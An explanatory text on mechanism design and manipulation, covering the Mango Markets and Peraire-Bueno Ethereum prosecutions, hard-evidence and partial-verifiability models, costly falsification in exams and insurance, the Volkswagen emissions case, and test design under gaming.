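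## How courts and regulators treat actions the mechanism allowed

When a mechanism cannot punish an outside action, the law may supply the penalty, F in the earlier inequality. Two American prosecutions tested this. The defendants had taken millions of dollars from blockchain systems by sending transactions and messages that the systems accepted.

Both cases included a charge of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money by deception. Prosecutors must prove a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or its equivalent that could influence what the recipient does. The factory manager makes a false statement if she falsifies her log. If she instead changes the total by holding machines back and then logs it truthfully, a law that requires a misrepresentation may not cover what she did.

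### The Mango Markets verdict

Avraham Eisenberg maintained that pushing up the price of MNGO and borrowing against the resulting profit was a legal trading strategy. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department said this was its first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency.

In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He accepted that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but ruled that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district. They needed to show that an essential part of those crimes had occurred in their district, the Southern District of New York.

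Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two connections to New York that prosecutors offered. A vendor for one of the exchanges Eisenberg used had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge found neither sufficient and vacated these two convictions, which canceled them without declaring Eisenberg innocent. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that prosecutors could still pursue the charges.

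The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg implied his collateral was valuable when he pressed Mango's "borrow" button. The judge replied that the program itself measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing the button meant promising to repay. He thought the button could just as well have said "access collateral".

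Eisenberg made no statement about what MNGO was worth, unlike a borrower who falsely tells a bank that his $1 million house is worth $3 million. The program looked up the price, and people really had traded at that price.

Prosecutors have had this difficulty outside cryptocurrency too. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) discusses manipulation carried out only through trading, with no allegedly false statement. Prosecutors have often tried to fit such cases into fraud law by arguing that the trades implied something false or that the trader owed the other side a duty of confidence. The firm cites Eisenberg's case as one of three recent decisions that show the limits of this approach.

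### The government's appeal

Prosecutors filed their arguments for restoring the wire fraud conviction on December 22, 2025. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that they made three main points:

- The ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. Mango's user guide also told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they had repaid their loans.
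- Fraud doesn't require a written contract. Courts regularly uphold convictions of people who made false promises without one.
- Mango's program was no different from the software banks use to approve loans. People controlled it and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

The user guide seems to be the prosecutors' best evidence because it directly challenges the judge's finding that borrowing carried no obligation. If Eisenberg promised to repay and never intended to, he made a false promise even though the program valued his collateral correctly. The comparison with banks is less helpful. It shows that someone can defraud a company through its software, as a loan applicant does by typing in a false income, but it does not identify anything false that Eisenberg said.

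The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute*, published on November 26, 2026, discusses the acquittal without mentioning a decision on appeal.

### Bait for trading bots

The second case concerned Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who took about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum in April 2023. Those traders were themselves exploiting other people through what traders call sandwich attacks. Transactions on Ethereum wait in a public queue before they enter a block, the next batch added to the ledger. If a waiting purchase will push a token's price from $1.00 to $1.10, a bot can buy just before it and sell just afterwards, earning up to ten cents per token, while the other buyer pays more than she would have otherwise.

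BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* explain how the brothers turned the method against the bots:

1. They placed eight purchases in the queue as bait, timed for when their own validator would propose the next block. A validator is a computer that helps run the blockchain.
2. The bots planned purchases just before the bait and sales just after it. An intermediary called a relay kept the planned block secret. It was supposed to reveal the contents only after the validator had signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged.
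3. The brothers' validator signed a version with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the contents.
4. The Ethereum network rejected the invalid block, so the brothers could publish another. They kept the bots' purchases in it, but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

The bots were left with almost worthless tokens. Ethereum penalizes a validator that signs two blocks for the same turn, and the brothers' validator lost about 1 ether, then worth roughly $1,800.

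A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers, ruling that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation. The bait transactions did not promise the bots anything, because someone who puts a purchase in a public queue does not agree to let others exploit it. Steptoe adds that the bait transactions went through less than a minute later.

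The signature looks more like a lie, because the validator committed to a block that could not be valid. However, the judge found that the false fields had no effect on the relay, which never checked them. She also found no proof that a validator's signature guarantees the block's validity. Signing might mean only that the validator will lose money if it does not go on to propose that block.

Under the first finding, a program that doesn't check its inputs may get less protection from fraud law than one that does. If the relay had checked the fields and a better forgery had passed the check, prosecutors could have pointed to a false statement that changed what the relay did. Under the second, the penalty works like a price, which here was about $1,800 for a gain of $25 million. Even losing the whole 32-ether deposit that Ethereum then required would have cost the validator less than $60,000.

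Prosecutors have had more success with spoofing, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel. Someone with shares to sell might post a large order to buy at $9.99, wait for others to raise their bids, sell to them and then cancel. Judge Clarke explained that spoofing can be a misrepresentation because the orders create a false appearance of demand in a regulated market whose rules forbid the practice. The brothers had not agreed to any comparable rules, and the trial evidence described how Ethereum's software worked rather than what its users had promised to do.

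### Is the code the law?

Some cryptocurrency users believe that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything on a blockchain that the program's code permits. One argument is that anyone can read the code in advance, but people may disagree about its purpose. Prosecutors had argued that the brothers broke an obligation to behave as honest validators. According to Protos, Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, worried that this theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

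Judge Clarke's ruling gives this worry some support. She held that users' expectations about how a system will work do not create promises, and that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud. But her ruling does not make everything the code permits lawful. Both judges gave weight to the lack of terms of use, which would not have mattered if the code were the only law. Steptoe suggests that binding terms or clearer rules might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to spoofing.

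The principle that "code is law" would also excuse theft. A thief who steals the secret key to someone's account and empties it sends transactions that the code accepts as valid. In Hurwicz's terms, the principle makes every feasible strategy legal, including those that exist only because of a programmer's mistake, so nobody can break the rules.

People who run blockchain programs don't always follow the principle. Mango's token holders made a deal with Eisenberg to get much of their money back. The blockchain Gnosis Chain changed its ledger through a fork to recover $9 million lost in a hack, according to DL News.

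### What the acquittals leave open

Judge Clarke decided only whether the evidence could support the charges. She expressly did not decide whether the brothers' behavior was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She noted that under the appeals court's earlier decisions, even contemptible conduct is not fraud without deception. Both rulings come from trial judges, whose decisions other courts may consider but do not have to follow.

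Someone acquitted of a criminal charge can still be ordered to pay money in a civil case. The SEC and the CFTC had sued Eisenberg over the Mango trades, and BTC-ECHO's *Mango Markets* reported that these civil cases were still pending when a court overturned his convictions in May 2025. Civil cases generally require less proof than criminal ones, and laws against market manipulation do not always require a false statement.

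Lawmakers can also forbid the harmful act itself. Fixing a sporting contest by bribery is a federal crime in the United States, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone lied about the score. A similar law for blockchains would need to define which transactions are illegal. A broad ban on exploiting a program's design could cover ordinary traders who profit from price differences, but a narrow ban would miss the next unexpected method.

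The rulings reduce the expected penalty, q × F, for exploits that involve no clear lie. Suppose someone could gain $25 million and thinks the chance of conviction is one in five. A fine would have to exceed $125 million to deter him. If the rulings lower his estimate to one in 20, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, more than most people could ever pay. Prison can deter someone who could not pay such a fine, but only if a criminal law covers what he plans to do. The prospect of a trial may also deter some people, since even the acquitted brothers spent two and a half years under indictment.

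### Rules that apply before trading begins

Regulators can try to prevent manipulation by controlling which bets an exchange offers. Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange must consider how easily someone could change the result, so the rule covers manipulation that leaves the final record accurate as well as lies.

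In the earlier inequality, the rule reduces Δp or raises c, so it can work even when nobody can identify or convict the manipulator. Changes such as settling the five-minute Bitcoin contract on a 60-second average would help a contract meet this standard. A mention contract is harder to repair because the speaker can decide the result with almost no effort. Limiting bets would reduce what the speaker could win but would not make the result harder to control.

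The standard sets no numerical threshold for "readily", and the exchange is the first to apply it. An exchange can usually list a new contract without waiting for approval by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies, even though the exchange earns fees from the trading. The CFTC issued a proposal in June 2026, which does not bind exchanges until the agency adopts it. Its staff followed on September 22 with an advisory on mention contracts, which does not have the force of a rule.

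The requirement also applies only to registered exchanges, and Mango opened without any such check.

France used gambling law instead. The ANJ announced its July 2026 order blocking Polymarket's website in a notice about the promotion of illegal gambling services. An illegal gambling case does not require proof of who tampered with the Paris weather sensor, or that anyone did, so the order does not punish whoever was responsible for the false reading. Polymarket can still offer bets on Paris weather to people in other countries, and any of them could pay someone in France to heat a sensor.

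## Evidence that only some agents can produce

A designer can ask participants to prove what they report instead of relying on penalties. For example, a bank can ask a borrower who claims a salary of $80,000 for his pay slips. If people who earn less cannot produce such pay slips, they cannot support the same claim, and the bank needs no penalty to deter them from making it.

Hard evidence is a document or other item that an agent can produce only if certain facts are true. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can prove that he found it by showing it. If he doesn't show it, nobody can tell whether he is hiding it or never found it, because nobody can search every possible hiding place.

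Economists call a person's private information his type. In the village that was deciding on a bridge, a person of any type could send any message, so a villager who valued the bridge at 20 could claim 40. Under partial verifiability, each type can send only some of the messages. A message is then partial proof, because it rules out every type that could not have sent it.

### When the best mechanism needs a lie

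Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the revelation principle still holds under partial verifiability. An example with three types shows how it can fail.

Suppose a company interviews employees whose skill is at level 1, 2 or 3. An employee can pass for one level above their own, but not two, and cannot pass for a lower level. The company offers a basic course, a, and an advanced course, b. Every employee wants b, but the company wants to give a to level 1 and b to levels 2 and 3.

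| True level | Levels he can claim | Course the company wants him to get | Result if claims of 2 and 3 earn b | Result if only a claim of 3 earns b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | a | Claims 2, gets b | Claims 1 or 2, gets a |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | b | Claims 2 or 3, gets b | Claims 3, gets b |
| 3 | 3 | b | Claims 3, gets b | Claims 3, gets b |

For employees at level 2 to get course b by telling the truth, a claim of 2 must earn b. But employees at level 1 can also claim 2, so no truthful mechanism gives everyone the right course. The company can give everyone the right course by offering b only to those who claim 3, although employees at level 2 must then exaggerate.

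The usual proof of the revelation principle fails here. It uses a mediator who tells each person's lie for him, and this mediator would claim level 3 for anyone who reported level 2. An employee at level 1 could therefore report level 2 and have the mediator claim level 3, which the employee could not have claimed himself.

Truthful mechanisms can do everything that other mechanisms can if Green and Laffont's nested range condition holds. The condition requires that if one type can claim to be another, he can also make every claim the other can make. If C(t) is the set of types that type t can claim to be, then

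if t′ is in C(t), every member of C(t′) is also in C(t)

The condition fails in the example because employees at level 1 can claim to be level 2, and those at level 2 can claim to be level 3, but those at level 1 cannot claim to be level 3. It would hold if a better interviewer caught every exaggeration by employees at level 1. The company could then give b to employees who claim level 2 or 3, and everyone could tell the truth. When the condition fails, truthful mechanisms fall short for some goals but can still achieve others, such as giving everyone the same course.

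### Presenting everything

In the interview, an employee's claim also serves as his proof. Bull and Watson separate claims from evidence, so anyone can claim to be any type but can present only the evidence he has.

Suppose the company asks for certificates instead of holding interviews. Employees at level 1 hold certificates 1 and 2, those at level 2 hold certificates 2 and 3, and those at level 3 hold only certificate 3. The company gives b to anyone who submits certificate 3. An employee at level 2 can now truthfully state his level and submit both his certificates. An employee at level 1 can lie about his level, but he cannot submit certificate 3.

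Bull and Watson call an evidence structure normal if each type can present something that only people with all of that type's evidence could present. Evidence is always normal if people can submit everything they hold. When evidence is normal, the designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which people state their types truthfully and present their fullest evidence. Deneckere and Severinov's *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (2008) develops an "Extended Revelation Principle" for agents who can send any combination of the messages available to them.

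If employees can submit only one certificate, they can still state their levels truthfully, but which certificate they should submit depends on the company's goal. An employee at level 2 must submit certificate 3 to show that he is not at level 1, and certificate 2 to show that he is not at level 3, so no single certificate can prove that he is at level 2.

Bull and Watson argue that evidence is usually normal in practice. One exception is when a hearing is too short for someone to present all their evidence. Suppose a buyer must pay for two machines unless both are broken. Buyer and seller know that at least one is broken, and they know which, but the court does not. The buyer has time to demonstrate only one fault.

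If both sides submit their cases simultaneously, the seller may claim that only the east machine is broken, while the buyer claims that both are and demonstrates the fault in the east machine. The court can't tell who is lying. But if the seller must speak first, the buyer can choose his demonstration after hearing her claim. If both machines are broken and she admits only to the east one, he demonstrates the fault in the west one. Bull and Watson prove that, setting aside random choices, no procedure with simultaneous submissions can always reach the right result in a case like this.

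Choosing at random which evidence to request can also help when there isn't time to check all of it. Suppose an employer wants to hire people who hold two licenses but can check only one. If applicants choose which license to show, someone with only one will show the one he has. The employer can instead let applicants claim to have both, then toss a coin to decide which to check. An applicant with one license fails half the time. If the job is worth $1,000 to him and he loses a $1,000 deposit when he fails, he gains nothing on average by lying. If the job required ten licenses and he lacked one, the deposit would have to be $9,000, because a single check would catch him only one time in ten.

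*Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) proves that random requests for evidence can achieve goals that fixed requests cannot. It treats presenting evidence as an action that a mediator recommends, rather than as a message. This allows it to use Myerson's (1982) more general revelation principle, which covers actions as well as reports and applies even if the nested range condition fails.

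### Checking agents against one another

When several people know the truth, one person's evidence can expose another's lie. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, describe a government that wants to allow a construction project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium, and scrap it if the threat is high. The construction firm always prefers a larger project, and an environmental organization always prefers a smaller one. Both know how serious the threat is, but the government does not.

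| True threat | What the firm can prove | What the organization can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medium | The threat is not low | Nothing |
| High | The threat is high | The threat is high |

Suppose the threat is medium. The organization would like to claim that it is high, and nobody has a document that refutes this. But if the threat were high, the organization could prove it and would want to, so the government can infer from the lack of proof that the threat is not high.

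The firm wants to claim that the threat is low, and only the firm has the document that refutes this. The government could buy the document. If the full project is worth $1 million more to the firm than the smaller one, an offer of $1.1 million is enough. This is expensive because the government pays whenever the firm has such a document. Banerjee and colleagues design a mechanism with fines and rewards that make people tell the truth, though in equilibrium nobody has to pay them.

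A simpler method is to fine both sides heavily whenever they disagree. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is any lie that each side expects the other to tell. UMA's voters have the same problem.

Banerjee and colleagues therefore require the right decision in every equilibrium, whatever the agents want. They prove that if the designer can impose fines and the agents can present all their evidence, this is achievable exactly when a condition called measurability holds. Measurability means that whenever the designer wants different decisions in two situations, at least one agent has different evidence available in them. If the firm had no document when the threat was medium, no evidence would distinguish a medium threat from a low one, so the government would have to make the same decision in both.

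### Lies that no document refutes

The government knows what evidence each side would have at each level of threat. In many disputes, however, an investigation may or may not turn up a useful document. Banerjee and Chen (2022) study this problem in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, using the example of a court that must award low, medium or high damages. The plaintiff and the defendant know the true level. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damages. She has it 60% of the time if the damages are medium, 40% of the time if they are high, and never if they are low.

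Suppose the damages are medium and the plaintiff claims they are high. No document can refute her, because the only one she might have is consistent with both levels. She has it 60% of the time when damages are medium and 40% of the time when they are high, so her claim could be exposed if she always presented it. But if she withholds it one time in three when she has it, she presents it 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of the time, exactly as often as she would if the damages were high.

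Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. They prove that if a perfect deception is possible and no evidence can refute the lie, no mechanism can reliably tell the two situations apart unless it depends on what the litigants want. So measurability is not enough when evidence is uncertain. The plaintiff's evidence differs between medium and high damages, but she can hide the difference.

A rare additional document can make the deception impossible. Suppose a plaintiff with high damages has proof of them 5% of the time, only the ordinary document 35% of the time, and neither 60% of the time. A plaintiff with medium damages never has the proof, so she can't produce the documents with these frequencies.

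The court sees only one case, so it can't count how often the proof appears. But the defendant knows the true damages, so the court can offer him a bet against the plaintiff's claim. He receives $1 if she does not produce the proof and pays $20 if she does. If the damages are high and she presents all her evidence, he loses five cents on average (0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $20). If they are medium, he always gains $1. He therefore accepts the bet only if her claim is false.

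Banerjee and Chen's full mechanism combines bets of this kind with payments that encourage people to present all their evidence. They do not intend it as a practical procedure. Few courts could assume, as their basic model does, that both litigants know the true damages and that everyone knows how likely each document is to exist.

### One forged certificate

All of these results assume that nobody can forge evidence. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) describes this standard assumption as a cost of presenting evidence that is zero for someone who has the evidence and infinite for someone who does not.

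Suppose an employee at level 1 obtains a forged certificate 3 that the company cannot distinguish from a real one. Employees who are really at level 3 hold only that certificate, so the company must give b to anyone who submits it alone, which the employee at level 1 can now do. The rule that worked before now gives b to everyone, and no other rule based on these certificates can give all three levels the right course. Asking for every certificate doesn't help, because the employee at level 1 can leave out his real ones.

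The same thing happens in the interview version if employees at level 1 learn to pass for level 3. They can then make every claim, so the nested range condition holds. Truthful mechanisms are again as good as any others, but only because no mechanism can do what the company wants.

Other forgeries would do no harm. If employees at level 2 or 3 could claim a lower level, they would have no reason to, because only a claim of 3 earns b. The company needs to prevent only one of the four false claims that the original example rules out, which is a claim of 3 by someone at level 1. In the terms used earlier, that claim, if possible, would be in A, the set of actions people can take, but not in M, the set covered by the proof.

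Forgery can also make the bet fail in the damages case. If a plaintiff with medium damages can forge the proof of high damages and presents it 5% of the time, she can again match the whole pattern. The defendant then loses five cents on average by betting against her false claim, just as he would if it were true.

A second source of evidence gives some protection against forgery. Suppose the environmental organization forges proof of a high threat when the threat is medium. If the government accepts the forgery, it scraps a project that it should only have shrunk. But the firm can prove a high threat only when the threat is high, so the government could ignore the organization's document and reward the firm for producing its own. To do this, the government must know that the organization can forge the proof and that the firm cannot.

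Forgery usually costs something, so an employee at level 1 will buy a false certificate only if the advanced course is worth more to him than the price and the risk of getting caught.

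## Evidence that can be faked at a cost

Some families give false addresses to get their children into better schools, and some doctors escalate a patient's treatment to move the patient up an organ waiting list. Perez-Richet and Skreta mention both in their work on score-based mechanisms. These are examples of costly falsification, producing false evidence at a cost that usually rises with the size of the lie. A designer who cannot prevent such lies can still try to make them cost more than they are worth.

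### Setting the mark too high on purpose

Suppose an examiner wants to pass exactly the people whose true score is at least 60. Passing is worth 10 to each candidate, and faking costs 2 per point, so nobody will fake more than five points. The lowest true score that passes is therefore

pass mark − (value of passing ÷ cost of faking a point)

If the examiner sets the pass mark at 60, everyone with a true score of at least 55 passes. To pass only those with a true score of at least 60, she should set the mark at 65. A candidate at 60 can then fake the five points he needs at a cost of 10, which is exactly what passing is worth to him, while a candidate at 59 would need six points at a cost of 12, which is more than he would gain.

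The right people now pass, but those who score between 60 and 65 must fake a higher score to do so. A candidate at 60 spends the full value of passing, and one at 64 spends 2. If their scores are evenly spread, they spend an average of 5 each, half the value of passing. Nobody else benefits from this spending, and a qualified candidate in this range who refuses to cheat fails.

The mark also stops working if some candidates can fake at a cost of 1 per point. They can afford ten false points, so they pass with a true score of 55 or more. Raising the mark to 70 would keep out the unqualified candidates in this group, but candidates who pay 2 per point would then need a true score of 65, so no single mark is right for both groups.

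### Paying less than the reported loss

An insurer can instead reduce the gain from a lie. After a storm damages a house, for example, each false dollar the owner adds to her claim might cost her 40 cents in payments to a builder who inflates the bill. She gains 60 cents from each false dollar if the insurer pays the full reported loss, but nothing if it pays 40 cents per reported dollar.

On its own, this would pay someone who lost $10,000 only $4,000. The insurer can add a fixed $6,000 to every claim without making exaggeration more attractive. A $10,000 loss is fully covered, but someone who lost $15,000 receives only $12,000, and someone who lost $5,000 receives $8,000. The last policyholder profits from the storm, so this contract is safe only for events that people cannot cause or invent.

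*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a general version of this problem. A risk-averse person shares the risk of an uncertain income with a risk-neutral partner, and the person can falsify that income at a cost. The model can also describe a firm that owes investors part of its profit and might hide some of that profit. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents falsification fixes the payment over the lowest range of incomes. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income.

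They also found that the best contract may have to allow some falsification. Suppose that adding e dollars to a claim costs e²/10,000. Adding $100 then costs only $1, so policyholders will exaggerate at least a little under any payment that rises with the reported loss. A flat payment would prevent this but would be poor insurance. If the insurer pays 50 cents per dollar claimed, every policyholder does best to add $2,500, which costs her $625 and brings in $1,250. Because they all add the same amount, the insurer can subtract $2,500 from each claim to recover the true loss. But each policyholder still wastes $625 on exaggerating, and anyone who reported honestly would be underpaid.

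Insurers can also check claims. Picard's *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025) describes costly checking by the insurer and costly falsification by the policyholder as the two main approaches in research on insurance fraud.

### When the designer can ask for the truth

The examiner's rule works only if some candidates lie, just as employees at level 2 had to claim level 3 in the earlier example. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) shows when a designer does not need such lies.

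Kephart's 2017 thesis of the same title gives the example of a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants it unless it is rotten, but the seller can use dyes and scents to disguise it. Making rotten produce look decent or decent produce look fresh costs 10, and making rotten produce look fresh costs 30. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. If the buyer accepts crates that look decent, the seller will disguise rotten ones. The buyer should therefore accept only crates that look fresh. The seller will then disguise decent produce, but not rotten produce.

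If the buyer can adjust the price, she can avoid this waste by paying 10 less for a crate that looks decent. A seller with decent produce then gains 10 whether he disguises it or not, so he has no reason to disguise it. A seller with rotten produce gains nothing by making it look decent.

Adjustable payments can always replace lies with honesty if the costs satisfy the triangle inequality. Writing c(a, x) for what it costs type a to pass as x, the condition is

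c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x)

It fails for the produce, because 30 is more than 10 + 10. The lower price worked only because a sale was worth the same to every seller. Suppose a sale is worth 12 to a seller with decent produce and 25 to a seller with rotten produce, who has no other buyer. Accepting only fresh-looking crates still works. But no discount would work, because it would have to be at least 15 to deter the seller of rotten produce and at most 12 for the seller of decent produce to accept it.

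The exam costs do satisfy the inequality. The examiner could pass everyone who honestly scores at least 60 and charge a fee of 2 for each point below 65. A candidate at 62 would then pay the examiner 6 instead of spending 6 on faking, and a candidate at 59 would still have no reason to fake a score of 60.

Many schools and regulators could not charge weaker applicants more. When payments are fixed, a stricter condition must hold for every achievable goal to be achievable with honest reports. If b can pass as c, then passing as b must cost a at least as much as passing as c. The exam fails this test because a candidate at 59 can pass as 60 for 2, but a candidate at 60 can pass as 65, which would cost the first candidate 12. When the condition fails, the designer must also work out which lie each type should tell, and Kephart notes that this search is computationally hard in general.

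### The best test as faking gets cheaper

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, looked for the best test, including tests that pass people at random. In their model, a designer announces a test, an agent who wants approval secretly alters the test's input, and an approver decides after seeing the result. The agent's cost rises as the altered input gets further from the truth.

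Their best test has a high pass mark but gives some people below it a chance of passing. In the exam example, this chance rises from zero at a score of 60 to certainty at 65. A candidate at 62 passes 40% of the time if he is honest, which is worth 4 to him. If he spends 6 to fake a score of 65, he passes for certain and his net gain is also 4. The examiner prefers him to fake because he is qualified. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification because it helps qualified people pass without helping unqualified ones. They prove that the best test must involve it.

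The cheaper it is to fake, the higher the pass mark must be. Suppose that true scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the maximum, and that the examiner's benefit from passing someone is his true score minus 60. If faking costs 0.25 per point, she must set the mark at 100. Everyone between 60 and 100 still passes, as she wants, but they all have to fake, again spending 5 on average. If faking costs any less, she can't raise the mark further, and some people below 60 pass too.

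| Cost of faking a point | Mark | Chance of passing, true score 60 or more | Chance at 55 | Chance at 40 | Average gain per candidate, after faking costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.75 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 80% | 35% | 20% | 3.20 |
| 0 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If faking costs 0.20 per point, a candidate at 55 could raise his score to 100 for 9 and gain 1 from a pass worth 10. The examiner gives him a 10% chance of passing with his real score, which is also worth 1, so he has no reason to fake. Without that chance, he would fake his score and pass every time.

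When faking costs 0.10 per point, she must also fail a fifth of the qualified candidates. If she passed slightly more of them, she would have to pass more unqualified candidates too, to keep the unqualified ones from faking. Candidates above 20 have an average true score of 60, so passing more of that whole group would gain her nothing, and she would also start passing people below 20. When faking is free, she learns nothing from the test and does best to fail everyone, because the average true score is 50.

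The last column shows that cheaper faking does not always benefit candidates. Perez-Richet and Skreta find the same rise and fall in their general model. Their result assumes that scoring badly on purpose is easier than faking a top score, and that one large exaggeration costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it.

In the exam, people only submit scores, but a designer could also ask for claims that people can make freely, such as an applicant's preferences. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that these claims are unnecessary if the designer does not need to request randomly chosen scores. She can then use a score-based mechanism, in which she announces the outcome for each submitted score and lets people decide which to submit.

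### Volkswagen's emissions software

Emissions testing is one of the main examples in *Test Design under Falsification*. In the United States, carmakers run most of these tests at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and retests some cars.

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017, the Justice Department announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars involved that were sold in the United States.

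A stricter limit would probably not have prevented Volkswagen's cheating. Once the software could recognize a test, hiding emissions of 40 times the limit cost little more than hiding emissions of twice the limit. Even if Volkswagen had foreseen a penalty of $7,300 per car, a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would have reduced the expected penalty to $730 per car. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not switch on the full emissions controls.

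Perez-Richet and Skreta show that detection can make a test useful even when faking is free. Suppose a carmaker has 30 clean models and 70 dirty ones. The regulator gains 1 by approving a clean model and loses 1 by approving a dirty one. It can see how many models the carmaker has disguised, but not which ones. If the test only separates clean from dirty, the carmaker disguises 30 dirty models. The regulator is then just willing to approve all 60 models that look clean, and its gains and losses cancel.

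A test with three grades does better. On average, it gives the top grade to 20 clean models, the middle grade to 10 clean and 10 dirty ones, and the bottom grade to the other 60. The regulator approves the top two grades, for a gain of 20. If the carmaker disguises even one dirty model as clean, the middle grade contains more dirty models than clean ones on average, and the regulator rejects it. The carmaker's best deception is again to disguise 30 models. About 20 of them get the top grade, as do 20 clean ones, so the carmaker gets 40 approvals, the same number as if it had been honest.

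When there are only two levels of quality, the best test of this kind always gives the regulator at least half of what it would gain from knowing the truth. The regulator could do better by rejecting every model whenever it detected any faking, but this would work only if carmakers believed it would reject clean models too, against its own interest.

### Responding less than the data seem to warrant

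The examiner's mark of 65 failed because the cost of faking differed from person to person. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study how a decision maker should respond to such differences.

Take a college that wants to match scholarships to students' preparation, η, but sees only a test score, x. It sets the scholarship at βx plus a constant, where β is the weight it gives the score. Students also differ in gaming ability, γ, which is how readily they can raise their scores without being better prepared. In the linear model,

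x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. A larger weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so the score reveals less about preparation.

Suppose m is 1, preparation and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. If the constant corrects for the averages, the college's mean squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences in preparation, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

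| Weight on the score | Error from ignoring preparation | Error from rewarding gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.590 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.682 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A college that chose its weight by studying old scores, from before they affected scholarships, would choose 1, which in this example is no better than ignoring the scores. If the college kept updating the weight as students responded, it could settle at 0.682, which is statistically correct for the scores that result from it. The best weight is lower, at 0.590, because a small cut from 0.682 makes the scores more informative by discouraging gaming and barely reduces how well the college uses the scores it has.

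The college must commit to this weight in advance. Once students have responded to a weight of 0.590, the statistically correct weight for their scores is 0.74, so the college will be tempted to raise the weight to that level. Competition makes restraint harder. A bank that deliberately gave too little weight to credit scores would lose out to its rivals, even if all banks would get better information by doing so together. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could justify government intervention.

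If every student had the same gaming ability, the college could subtract its effect, as the insurer subtracted $2,500 from every claim. The advice can also reverse if the college values gaming ability itself, for example because students who prepare well for tests also do well in later courses.

### Faking a score or earning it

Studying can raise a candidate's true score as well as the measured one. If the exam's candidates can raise their true scores at a cost of 2 per point, the examiner should move the pass mark back to 60. Everyone who starts at 55 or above will then study enough to reach it, and everyone who passes will be qualified. A pass mark of 65 would exclude candidates between 55 and 60 who could have become qualified.

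*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) extends this comparison to applicants who must meet two criteria. For example, a bank may need enough liquid assets, which it can sell quickly, and an acceptable leverage ratio, which limits how much it relies on debt. If regulators check liquidity first, the bank can acquire liquid assets for that test and get rid of them before the leverage test. It can't do this if regulators check both at once.

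Simultaneous tests are best if applicants really improve. The regulator can set both tests at its true criteria, because anyone who passes meets both at the same time. Under mild conditions, testing in a random order works just as well.

Qiu and Shan find that if applicants can only fake, the regulator does better to give the tests one after the other in a fixed order and make them stricter than the true criteria. Any procedure needs strict tests to keep out unqualified applicants, but these also exclude some qualified ones. A fixed order makes faking easier, so more qualified applicants pass. These results assume that the regulator's first priority is to never approve an unqualified applicant.

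### If the cost of faking collapses

All these rules depend on the designer's estimate of what faking costs. Suppose the examiner set the pass mark at 65 because a false point costs 2, and a new tool cuts that cost to 0.50. Everyone with a true score of at least 45 can now pass. She could restore the right result by raising the pass mark to 80, but qualified candidates with true scores between 60 and 80 would then have to fake, four times as many as before.

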